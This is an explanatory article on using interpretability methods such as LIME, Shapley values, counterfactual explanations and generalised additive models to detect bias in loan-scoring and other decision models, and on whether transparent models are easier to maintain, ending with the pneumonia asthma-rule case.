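# Interpretability as a way to detect bias in AI models, and the claim that transparent models are easier to maintain

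## What interpretability, bias and maintainability mean

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, and the word also covers the methods for finding out. Advocates argue that people who can see how a model works can also see whether it discriminates or relies on signals unrelated to its task, and that they can more easily correct it and keep it working as conditions change. Both claims appear in surveys of the field. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list help with bias among the reasons to design for interpretability, and add that understanding a system better can lead to correcting its deficiencies. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, make much the same points under the headings of fairness and debugging.

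A bank might score loan applications with a model that uses postcode but not ethnicity. Where people of one ethnic background live close together, postcode may affect the scores as ethnicity would have. Ethnicity is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic on which decisions should not or may not depend. Postcode is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2023), a British consumer body, names postcode, credit history and lower income as data that can overlap with protected characteristics in this way. The bank would want to know whether its model penalises an ethnic group through postcode and, if so, whether its staff can stop that without making the rest of the model worse.

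Discrimination by proxy can also harm people outside the targeted group. Acas, which advises British employers and workers, gives the example of a business owner who is prejudiced against Polish people and avoids recruiting from an area where many of them live. The area's other residents lose out as well. The owner uses the proxy knowingly, but a trained model can rely on one without anyone being aware of it.

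### How a model learns what nobody intended

Engineers produce the bank's scoring rule through supervised learning instead of writing it by hand. They collect records of past loans, which show what the bank knew about each applicant and whether the applicant repaid. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. To turn predictions into decisions, the bank sets a threshold and refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above it.

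A model trained this way learns whatever correlates with the outcome, whether or not it should rely on that correlation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a critical essay, gives the example of a collection of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on it might label every orange object a basketball. It would still pass the usual test, because the test pictures come from the same collection, where orange objects are always basketballs.

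The bank's archive may have quirks too. Suppose its loan officers once gave worse terms to borrowers in certain neighbourhoods, and some of those borrowers defaulted because of the terms. The archive now links those postcodes to default, and a model trained on it will reproduce the link. *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues, 2024), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), points out that leaving ethnicity out of the inputs does not prevent this.

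### Transparent models and post hoc explanations

A transparent model is simple enough in form for a person to read its rules or terms directly. The plainest kind is the linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An invented version of the bank's model might be:

score = 300 + 4 × (years in current job) − 30 × (missed payments) − 25 × (lives in area N)

If the pass mark is 280, an applicant with five years in the job and one missed payment scores 300 + 20 − 30 = 290 and gets the loan. The same applicant living in area N scores 265 and is refused. Anyone who reads the formula can see the 25-point penalty and whom it affects before the bank refuses anyone.

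Short decision trees, rule lists and generalised additive models belong to the same family. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve instead of a fixed weight, so a reader can plot the curves one by one. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* cites a technical report in which the credit-scoring company FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model.

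A model's form does not guarantee that anyone can understand it. A linear model with many thousands of inputs, or a very deep tree, may be harder to understand than a small neural network. Weights can also mislead people who read them one at a time. In the same essay's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Similarly, the bank's 25-point postcode penalty might shrink, grow or change sign if its engineers added income to the formula.

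An opaque model, usually a large neural network, is one whose computation nobody can follow by reading it. Mumuni and Mumuni write that accuracy generally tends to rise as interpretability falls, though they note that simple models are competitive on simpler problems. People explain an opaque model's behaviour with post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. Many of these are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in a prediction. For a refused applicant, an attribution might assign most of the refusal to the postcode.

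The attribution looks like the weight in the formula, but the weight of −25 is part of the model's calculation, while the attribution comes from a second calculation about the first. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that such explanations may not reflect how the model actually reached its prediction, so an inspector with a post hoc explanation has to check both the model and the explanation. Some researchers instead study the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

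### Three things called bias

People who say that a model is biased may mean any of three things, and a method that detects one can miss the others.

**Unequal results between groups** occur when a model approves fewer people from one group or makes more mistakes about them. This can happen even if the model uses no protected attribute, proxy or irrelevant signal. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues imagine an algorithm trained on spending data from a banking app whose customers are mostly men. It applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule fits men's spending better, so its predictions for women are worse.

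**Use of a protected attribute or its proxy** concerns how the model reaches its decisions, whatever the totals look like. Suppose the bank's applicants from one ethnic group live mainly in area N and have, on average, fewer missed payments than everyone else. After the 25-point penalty, the bank approves 60% of them and 60% of the other applicants, but some people have still lost a loan because of where they live.

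**Reliance on a spurious cue** means using a signal that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task, like the orange of the basketballs. Suppose the bank's collections department retypes the file of every defaulted loan in capital letters. A model trained on the archive may learn that capitals mean default, and then refuse new applicants who type that way. If typing in capitals is equally common in every group, the model is wrong, but no group does worse than another. The field's nickname for this is "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the person asking.

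The postcode case can involve all three senses, which is partly why they are easy to confuse. Their boundaries are also unclear. Income carries some information about ethnicity, so in the widest sense it is also a proxy, yet few people would forbid a lender to ask what an applicant earns. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues address this by reserving the word bias for *unjustified* differences between groups, and by allowing that affordability may justify some of the gap in lending. Deciding whether a difference is justified requires a judgement about lending and fairness, which nobody can make from the model alone.

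The law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, while disparate impact means applying a policy that is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms a protected group, without a legitimate rationale. The nearest British equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination, under section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010*.

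The difference now matters more in American lending. For decades, the equal credit regulation issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) allowed for an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for disparate impact. The CFPB removed the test in April 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) still bans disparate treatment, but the ban covers a neutral criterion such as postcode only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy with the intention of helping or harming a group. Two organisations sued in October to undo the change, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). If the rule stands, cases under that statute will depend less on gaps in approval rates and more on what the model contains and what its makers intended. Inspection can help establish what the model contains. A weight of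 −25, for example, is good evidence that the bank penalises area N, but it doesn't indicate whether anyone meant to.

### Outcome tests

An outcome test is an older way to look for discrimination. It compares a model's decisions across groups or matched cases, and does not require anyone to understand the model. In the crudest version, the bank counts the share of each ethnic group that it approves. A more careful version compares only similar applicants, such as those who have jobs and similar credit histories. The bank can also submit the same application twice, changing only the postcode, and see whether the decision changes. Regulators make such comparisons too. The FCA's *An empirical analysis of pricing differences by demographic characteristics* (2025) compares interest rates, fees and other mortgage terms across groups of UK borrowers.

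Outcome tests work equally well on a four-term formula and on a network with billions of parameters. Interpretability therefore improves on them only if it helps the bank find biases that a comparison of decisions would miss, find biases sooner, or better understand what to change.

Inspecting a model can be useful because outcome tests have weaknesses. Comparing ethnic groups requires a record or estimate of each applicant's ethnicity, which many lenders lack. Small groups give unreliable figures. Someone also has to decide which applicants are comparable, and a bank that compares only people with equal incomes takes any income gap between groups as given. Most importantly, a test covers only the groups and inputs that someone thought to test. Where data on personal characteristics are missing, one fallback that Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues found in the literature is for people to inspect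 the model's variables and rules and judge which might cause bias, an approach they describe as "intuition-based".

### Finding, confirming and removing

Claims about interpretability and bias often run together three achievements of very different difficulty.

*Finding* a bias means discovering one that nobody suspected, as when an analyst at the bank reads through the model and notices the penalty for area N. *Confirming* a bias means checking a suspicion, as when a customer complains and the analyst looks up the postcode in the model and finds the penalty. Confirming is much easier, since the analyst knows where to look and what would count as an answer. It is also the task where interpretability has the least advantage over an outcome test, because anyone who suspects the postcode can change it and see whether the decision changes.

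Finding a bias and confirming one require different evidence. To show that a method finds biases, researchers must test it with people who have not been told what is wrong with the model. If they want to show that it confirms a suspected bias, they must also test it on models without that bias, because a method that flags every model cannot distinguish biased models from unbiased ones.

*Removing* a bias means changing the model so that it no longer has the bias but still does its job. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that interpretability helps "to detect, and consequently, correct from bias in the training dataset", but correcting a bias after detecting it takes a good deal of work. Deleting the postcode and retraining is often ineffective, according to Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, because the bias may simply move to other inputs that carry the same information, and deleting all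 of those may make the model much less accurate. The absence of the postcode from the new formula would therefore be little evidence that the bias is gone. The bank has to repeat its outcome test and measure how well the model still predicts default.

### Maintainability

The second claim, that transparent models are easier to maintain, borrows a term from software engineering. The current international standard for software quality, as reproduced on the reference site arc42, defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product to correct it, improve it or adapt it to new circumstances. The word "intended" matters because a model that its statisticians can adjust in an afternoon may be too hard for the branch staff who inherit it to modify. Interpretability also depends on who is trying to understand the model.

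The standards divide maintainability into five parts. Two of them, modularity and reusability, concern how separable the pieces of a system are and whether engineers can use them again elsewhere. The other three bear more directly on trained models:

- Analysability is how easily people can diagnose a fault, or work out what a proposed change would affect. Refusals in area N have doubled since spring, and the bank wants to know why.
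- Modifiability is how easily they can make the change without introducing new defects.
- Testability is how easily they can set criteria for the changed system and check that it meets them. This is awkward for a lender, since nobody has a list of the correct decisions.

In *Maintainability Definition, Scoping, and Measurement for Machine Learning Systems*, Habibullah, Garcia Diaz and colleagues adapt this scheme to machine learning. They tie a model's modifiability to how hard it is to retrain on new or altered data, and write that its analysability and testability depend strongly on its explainability. This supports the claim that transparent models are easier to maintain, but they assert it in passing and measure the modularity of the surrounding code instead. On their definition, the claim also only partly covers modifiability, since a model can be easy to read and still laborious to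 retrain.

Maintaining a trained model differs from maintaining ordinary software because most of the model's behaviour comes from data. In ordinary software, a programmer can rewrite a faulty line. An engineer could do something similar with the bank's four-term formula by setting the postcode weight to zero by hand, but the other weights were fitted alongside it and may no longer be the best ones. A large network usually has no such line to edit, so engineers correct the data or the training procedure and train again. The new model may differ from the old one in ways nobody intended.

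Models also need maintenance when no one has made a mistake, because of drift, which is change over time in the data a model receives or in how that data relates to the right answer. For example, new housing might bring different people to area N, or a recession might make a formerly safe occupation risky. American credit rules require lenders to check for drift in some cases. For a scoring system to qualify as statistically sound, and so be allowed to use an applicant's age, the CFPB requires the lender to revalidate it periodically. The lender might check how many borrowers in each score band have fallen behind on payments, or compare recent applicants with the population used in the first validation. If the system no longer predicts risk soundly, the lender must adjust it.

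Models that drift are usually retrained on newer data, which can bring back a bias that was removed earlier. Applicants whom a bank refuses never get the chance to repay, so the next training data contains few successful borrowers from the neighbourhoods that the last model marked down. A bank that removed its postcode penalty would have to check for it again after every retraining, including in inputs that were previously harmless.

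## What a model's logic can and cannot prove about discrimination

If the bank replaces its four-term formula with an opaque model trained on its loan records, its staff can no longer read off the penalty for area N. They need a post hoc explanation instead, usually LIME, Shapley values or a counterfactual explanation. Each of these explains a single decision, so an auditor checking for discrimination must combine explanations for many applicants. Even accurate explanations may not show whether the model discriminates, because a model can ignore a protected attribute and still give two groups very different results, or use the attribute and give them the same results.

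### Explaining one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. To explain a refusal, LIME makes a large number of altered copies of the application, runs each through the model and records the scores. It then fits a short linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

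L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

f is the bank's model, and πₓ measures how close each copy is to the applicant x. L adds up the squared differences between f and g, giving the most weight to the closest copies. Ω penalises g for being complicated, for example by capping the number of inputs it may use.

Ribeiro and his co-authors tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME gave large weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Nobody had planted this spurious cue, so LIME exposed a real flaw, though experiments with planted cues are a stricter test.

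LIME's inventors acknowledge that no linear formula will describe the model's behaviour well if that behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the applicant. LIME also generates the altered copies by random sampling, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as one source of uncertainty in the weights.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as players and divide up the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. Imagine revealing the applicant's details one at a time and noting how far each one moves the expected prediction. The movement depends on what is already known, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

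φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the full set of inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out input i. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only division in which the shares add up to the prediction, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If 10% of the bank's applicants live in area N, a resident's postcode gets −25 × (1 − 0.1) = −22.5 points, and the postcode of an applicant who lives elsewhere gets +2.5.

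A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the application that would flip the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations in the debate over automated decisions and European data protection law. The applicant from area N who scored 265 needs 280. Living elsewhere would raise the score to 290, a clean payment record would raise it to 295, and four more years in the job would raise it to 281. Which of these changes is smallest depends on how someone chooses to compare, for example, moving house with four more years of work.

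### Comparing counterfactuals across groups

In *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2022) describe PreCoF, a method that uses counterfactuals to test for two kinds of bias. Explicit bias means that the model uses the protected attribute directly, and they search for it by looking for counterfactuals that change only that attribute. Implicit bias means that a neutral-looking input substantially disadvantages the protected group. To look for it, they remove the protected attribute, retrain the model, and compare which inputs the counterfactuals change most often in each group.

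Goethals and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts reoffending, using records of young offenders in Catalonia. Among foreigners whom the model expected to reoffend, 25% would have received the opposite prediction if the record had listed them as locals. The reverse never happened. After they removed foreign status and retrained the model, the counterfactuals for foreigners changed "national group" more often than those for locals did. National group is a clear proxy for foreign status, and they concede that an analyst might have spotted it without the method. They expect the method to be more useful where a proxy is less obvious.

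Many developers restrict counterfactuals to changes that people could realistically make. This suits an applicant who wants advice but not an auditor, because it excludes results like "change your native language to English", which would be useless as advice but would reveal bias.

Other researchers compare how large a change each group needs to get a better decision, which they call the cost of recourse. This cost can be higher for the group that the model's own rules favor. *GLOBE-CE* (2023) includes a decision tree biased against women, yet recourse was harder for men because of how the data were distributed. In a user study, seven of eight people who saw explanations from an older method, AReS, reported a bias in recourse, but none described it correctly.

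### Why ignoring group membership does not equalise results

Suppose the bank has 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. Its model approves everyone who lives in the north of the city and refuses everyone in the south. Group membership is not an input, so nobody's decision would change if they belonged to the other group but kept the same address. But 400 of the applicants from group A live in the north, compared with 100 from group B, so the bank approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

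Researchers call this redundant encoding because the other inputs already carry the information in the missing column. An attribution of zero to group can be correct however large the gap in approvals is. Comparing counterfactuals may not help either. Every refused applicant, from either group, would get the same one, "live in the north", so its frequency among refused applicants is 100% in both groups. The groups differ only if the auditor counts all applicants, and the frequencies are then 20% and 80%, which are the refusal rates an outcome test would have given.

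*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) addresses this problem. A second model guesses each person's sex or race from the other inputs, and the researchers check whether the change that would get the person approved also changes the guess. In the example, moving an applicant from south to north would change the guess from B to A, which shows that the postcode is a proxy. On the datasets they tried, the guess changed much more often for women and for people who were not white than for men and white people, although the decision models did not have sex or race as inputs.

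Conversely, a model can use group membership and produce equal results. Suppose a college admits anyone who scores at least 70 on a test, and two groups of applicants are equally well prepared. In each group, 40% would score at least 60 on their first attempt and 20% would score at least 70. Everyone in group A retakes the test and gains ten points, but nobody in group B can afford to retake it. The college's model adds ten points to every group B score, so it admits 40% of each group. Without the bonus, it would admit 40% of group A and 20% of group B.

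Inspecting this model would show a large weight on a protected attribute, although comparing admission rates would show no difference between the groups. A matched test would also show the attribute's effect, since a score of 65 gets a member of group B admitted and a member of group A refused. Judging whether the bonus is fair requires deciding whether unequal access to retakes justifies it. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) uses retakes to make a similar point, that leaving out a protected attribute is not always the fairer choice.

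Low reliance on a protected attribute is not sufficient for equal group outcomes, since the postcode model does not rely on group at all and its outcomes are still unequal. Low reliance is also not necessary, because the college example has equal outcomes despite heavy reliance on group.

A model can approve two groups at different rates without any proxy or unequal test if the groups' base rates differ. A base rate is how common the predicted outcome is in a group. If 90% of one group and 75% of another would repay their loans, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 90% of the first group and 75% of the second, even if it didn't use group membership. To equalise the approval rates, the bank would have to apply different standards to the two groups or accept worse predictions.

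### One model, two attributions

Two auditors can also calculate Shapley values correctly for the same model and disagree about whether group matters. Suppose now that everyone in the north of the city belongs to group A and everyone in the south to group B. The model still reads only the postcode. It outputs 1 for the north and −1 for the south, and half the applicants live in each, so its average output is 0. An auditor adds a column for group, which is an exact copy of the postcode, and asks how much group contributed to a northern applicant's prediction of 1.

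The formula needs a prediction for each set of known inputs, including when only the group is known. The model cannot run without a postcode, so the auditor has to fill one in. Under the conditional convention, the auditor draws the postcode from applicants who share the known details. All members of group A live in the north, so the expected prediction is 1. Under the marginal convention, the auditor draws the postcode from all applicants. Half of those draws give 1 and half give −1, so the expected prediction is 0.

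| What is known | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode only | 1 | 1 |
| Group only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two inputs can be revealed in either order. Under the conditional convention, group adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5, and postcode gets the other 0.5. Under the marginal convention, group adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0 and postcode gets 1. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the same case with outputs of 0 and 1, where the unused copy gets either 0.25 or 0, depending on the convention.

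The marginal value shows whether the prediction would move if someone altered the group column and left the rest of the file alone. It is zero because the model never reads that column. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that this alteration changes the numbers entering the model, not the world. A marginal value of zero therefore doesn't mean that the applicant would have got the same decision after growing up in the other group. The conditional value measures how much learning the applicant's group changes the prediction one should expect, which is a great deal in a segregated city.

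In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of value. Then they replaced as many as ten inputs with their averages, in order of rank, and tracked the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking gave credit to inputs that barely affected the model. Marginal values are therefore more useful to a refused applicant who wants to know what to change.

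Conditional values can help find proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on 25,535 people in an American health survey, without using body mass index as an input. Conditional values still assigned body mass index some of the credit because it correlates with inputs such as waist size. The researchers suggest that an auditor could detect hidden dependence on an excluded protected attribute in the same way. They also note that a simple correlation analysis could find the proxies, so the advantage over simpler methods may be small.

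Both conventions have drawbacks, a problem that Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The marginal convention runs the model on people who could not exist, such as a member of group A living in the south. The training data included no such people, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against realistic applicants but not against the unrealistic ones that the explanation method generated.

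Conditional values depend on which columns the auditor lists. In the segregated city, group gets 0.5 if the list contains group and postcode. If the auditor adds another column that matches them exactly, such as the name of the local school district, each column gets one third, although the model has not changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures for this reason.

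Researchers have not settled on one convention. Lundberg and Lee defined their values conditionally, but approximated them by assuming that inputs are independent, which gives marginal values. Janzing and colleagues think the definition was wrong and that marginal values are the right ones. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also rejects the conditional approach when inputs are correlated, while *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional values, warns that marginal values can mislead in the same situation. If an audit reports "group: 0" without naming its convention, the reader cannot tell whether the audit has ruled out a proxy.

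### Seven claims about explanation and fairness

Deck and colleagues examined how often researchers skip over such problems. They searched for work on explanation and fairness published from 2016 to September 2022, found 1,003 records, narrowed them to 122 and followed citations until they had 175 articles. They sorted what these articles say into seven recurring claims, and raised objections to each:

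- **Explanation helps achieve fairness**, with no kind of fairness specified. Deck and colleagues quote Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who describe explainability as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness in ML models". But people can understand a model perfectly and still find it unfair, and they can check some fairness criteria without any explanation.
- **Explanation lets people report on formal fairness**, meaning mathematical criteria such as equal approval rates. Some articles took a low attribution for a protected attribute as a guarantee of equal rates, which redundant encoding and differing base rates rule out.
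- **Explanation helps people trace unfairness to its source.** The tracing requires a definition of unfairness. Many methods recognise discrimination only where two people who differ in nothing but the protected attribute get different results.
- **Explanation helps people reduce unfairness.** Developers who strip out group-specific patterns can make matters worse. Hateful language varies with the group it targets, for example, so a detector that takes the target into account can be both more accurate and fairer.
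- **Explanation informs people's judgement of fairness.** A company that chooses which explanation to release has an incentive to pick the least revealing one, and a person who sees only the explanation of their own case cannot detect a false one.
- **Explanation makes people regard a system as fairer.** In one study, people's ratings depended mainly on whether they got the result they wanted. In another, explanations increased trust even when the researchers had presented the system as unfair.
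- **Explanation lets people apply their own ideas of fairness**, for instance by overruling the model. Deck and colleagues found little evidence of a practical benefit, and cite work in which people relied on the model too much or too little.

Deck and colleagues conclude that many of the claims are vague, lack a moral argument for the standard they use, or overstate what explanation methods can do. They criticize arguments and don't measure how often explanations mislead auditors in practice. They still regard the methods as one tool among many. They accept, for example, that once people have agreed which inputs are legitimate, attributions can help show whether a model relies on them.

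### The case for looking at how a decision is made

Defenders of inspection reply that people care not only about equal outcomes but also about whether an institution reached its decision fairly, which researchers call procedural fairness. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are alike in everything except their group. The bank approves both, but its model rewards one more for income and penalises the other more for debt.

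In an invented example, a bank lends to applicants who score at least 0. The first applicant gets +40 for income and −10 for debt, which totals 30. The second gets +30 and −20, which totals 10, so both get the loan. If both then borrow more and their debt penalties double, the first still passes with 20, but the second drops to −10 and the bank refuses. Comparing only the original decisions would have missed this difference between the applicants.

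Popoola and Sheppard turn this into a formal condition. If E is the explanation, X the inputs that are relevant to the task and A the group, then

P(E | X = x, A = a) = P(E | X = x, A = b)

In words, applicants who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same explanations, or the same mix of them, whatever their group.

An outcome test could still detect the unequal treatment in this example. A model gives identical results for identical inputs, so it can treat these two applicants differently only if it reads their group or a proxy for it. A tester who swapped that input and compared scores instead of decisions would see the score change from 30 to 10. The bank that approved 60% of both groups despite its penalty for area N is a stronger case for inspection, because a tester would discover the penalty only by thinking to vary the postcode.

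Goethals and colleagues add a legal argument. European law allows some indirect discrimination if it is necessary and proportionate, so a court has to know which input disadvantages a group before it can decide whether the lender may use it. A gap in approval rates does not show which input is responsible. They want independent auditors to identify it, because explanation methods often disagree and a model's owner could choose the most flattering result.

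Deck and colleagues accept that explanations concern procedure more than outcomes, but they think researchers define procedure too narrowly. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal listed six elements of a fair procedure: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias, and the possibility of correction. Explanations may help suppress bias, but correction requires something like an appeals process. Deck and colleagues also doubt that LIME, Shapley values or counterfactuals reveal much about procedure, because they mostly describe how outputs respond to inputs. Popoola and Sheppard go further and write that post hoc methods cannot certify a fair procedure. The procedural argument therefore supports transparent models, such as rule lists or additive models, more than it supports explanations of opaque ones.

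### When explanations are worse for one group

Post hoc explanations can also be less accurate for some people than for others. Researchers first studied this in small models trained on tables of data. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) extended the work to text in *Gender Bias in Explainability*. They applied six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's version of Shapley values), to five language models. They scored how faithful, stable and simple the explanations were. One test of faithfulness removes the words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's prediction falls.

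Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant gap between male and female inputs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In 54.8%, the gap was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. The gaps persisted in models trained from scratch on pairs of sentences that were identical except for words such as "he" and "she". The researchers concluded that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the problem.

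Those sentence pairs are an extreme case, because the model's task was to identify the gender. The gaps were less common on records of criminal defendants, which the researchers had rewritten as short texts. Two standard measures of faithfulness showed a gap in 63% of runs on these texts, and two gentler versions of them showed one in fewer than 40%.

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports some success in making a language model's explanations match human reasons more evenly across demographic groups. The researchers trained the model to suppress demographic information and to base its output on the words that people had marked as reasons. This made its explanations more plausible, but an explanation can match the reasons people would give and still misdescribe how the model reached its output.

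Companies can also use large language models to turn Shapley values into letters that applicants can understand, which adds another step where errors can occur. Van Den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested this step with five language models. They trained decision models without protected attributes on four datasets covering credit, employment and education. For 100 people with unfavourable predictions in each dataset, they had the language models explain the three inputs with the largest Shapley values, with the person's protected attributes shown, hidden or swapped.

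The smaller language models often replaced the true explanation with a more plausible one. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because more experience sounds better. This level of experience was found in 53% of women and 26% of men. As a result, the explanation was right about whether the most important input helped or hurt the employee for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

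This error also affected younger employees more often, but changing the employee's stated age group had no significant effect on it. The error came from the experience figure, not the age label, so hiding protected attributes could not remove it. This is another case of redundant encoding, here in the explanation. The two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant group differences in accuracy.

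Greater accuracy did not prevent every disparity. In data on law school applicants, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations for non-white applicants stated that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, their figure fell to 10%. The statements took up space in explanations limited to 250 words. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the inputs outside the top three when the researchers showed race and 28.0% when they hid it.

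## Inspections of models built for real decisions

Because post hoc explanations can mislead, some developers prefer to build models that people can read directly. Generalised additive models can be read this way and sacrifice little accuracy. Two of the best-documented inspections examined models of this type, one for pneumonia patients and one for welfare applicants. Both models had serious problems, but reading them revealed only those in the pneumonia model. In two other well-known cases, involving a secret score for criminal defendants and a family of X-ray classifiers, the inspectors had no readable model.

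### How a generalised additive model works

A generalised additive model adds up one curve per input:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability that a patient will die. β₀ is a baseline that applies to everyone, and each f is a curve. The link function g converts a probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that adding contributions never produces a probability outside 0 to 100%.

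*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia model in which age contributes −0.27 to the log-odds of death for patients under 50, roughly 0 at age 70 and +0.35 at 86. If the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and the patient's other inputs contribute nothing, the predicted risks are about 8%, 10% and 14%.

Caruana and his co-authors plot each term as a graph, with the input on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the risk on the vertical axis. They centre every curve so that its average contribution is zero, which means values above zero raise the risk and values below zero lower it. They also draw all the curves to the same vertical scale, which makes the influential ones easy to spot.

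A separate curve for each input cannot capture how inputs act in combination, so the researchers add a few terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ). Each term depends on two inputs and is shown as a heat map. In the pneumonia model, the term for age and cancer is highest for the youngest cancer patients, while among patients without cancer it rises with age. To choose the pairs, the researchers first fit all the single-input curves, then rank every possible pair by how well it explains the remaining errors. For the pneumonia model, they keep 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 inputs.

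An explainable boosting machine is a model of this type that fits its curves with very small decision trees. The algorithm starts from the baseline and computes its errors. It fits a tree to those errors using only one input, say age, and adds a fraction of the tree's correction to the predictions. It then does the same with the next input, and cycles through all the inputs many times. The sum of all the age trees is the age curve. The algorithm repeats this process on random resamples of the data, averages the resulting curves, and uses the spread between them to calculate error bars.

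Older methods fit smooth curves called splines. Caruana and colleagues used boosted trees, which can produce sudden steps, and found that their version was more accurate than splines and showed details that splines smoothed away. Some of those details may be real and others noise.

### The asthma rule in the pneumonia model

The best-known success of inspection dates from the mid-1990s. A large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived.)

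The project also tried a method that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that kept them alive.

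The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma but worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received prompt care, and the network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The team chose logistic regression for use with patients, although it was less accurate.

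Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to 14,199 patients from one of the original datasets. It reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a standard opaque method. The asthma term was again below zero, which meant that asthma appeared to lower the risk, and anyone could see the term and remove it. The researchers already knew about asthma, but they also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. They suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but left the question for further investigation. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) added heart disease and obstructed airways to the list.

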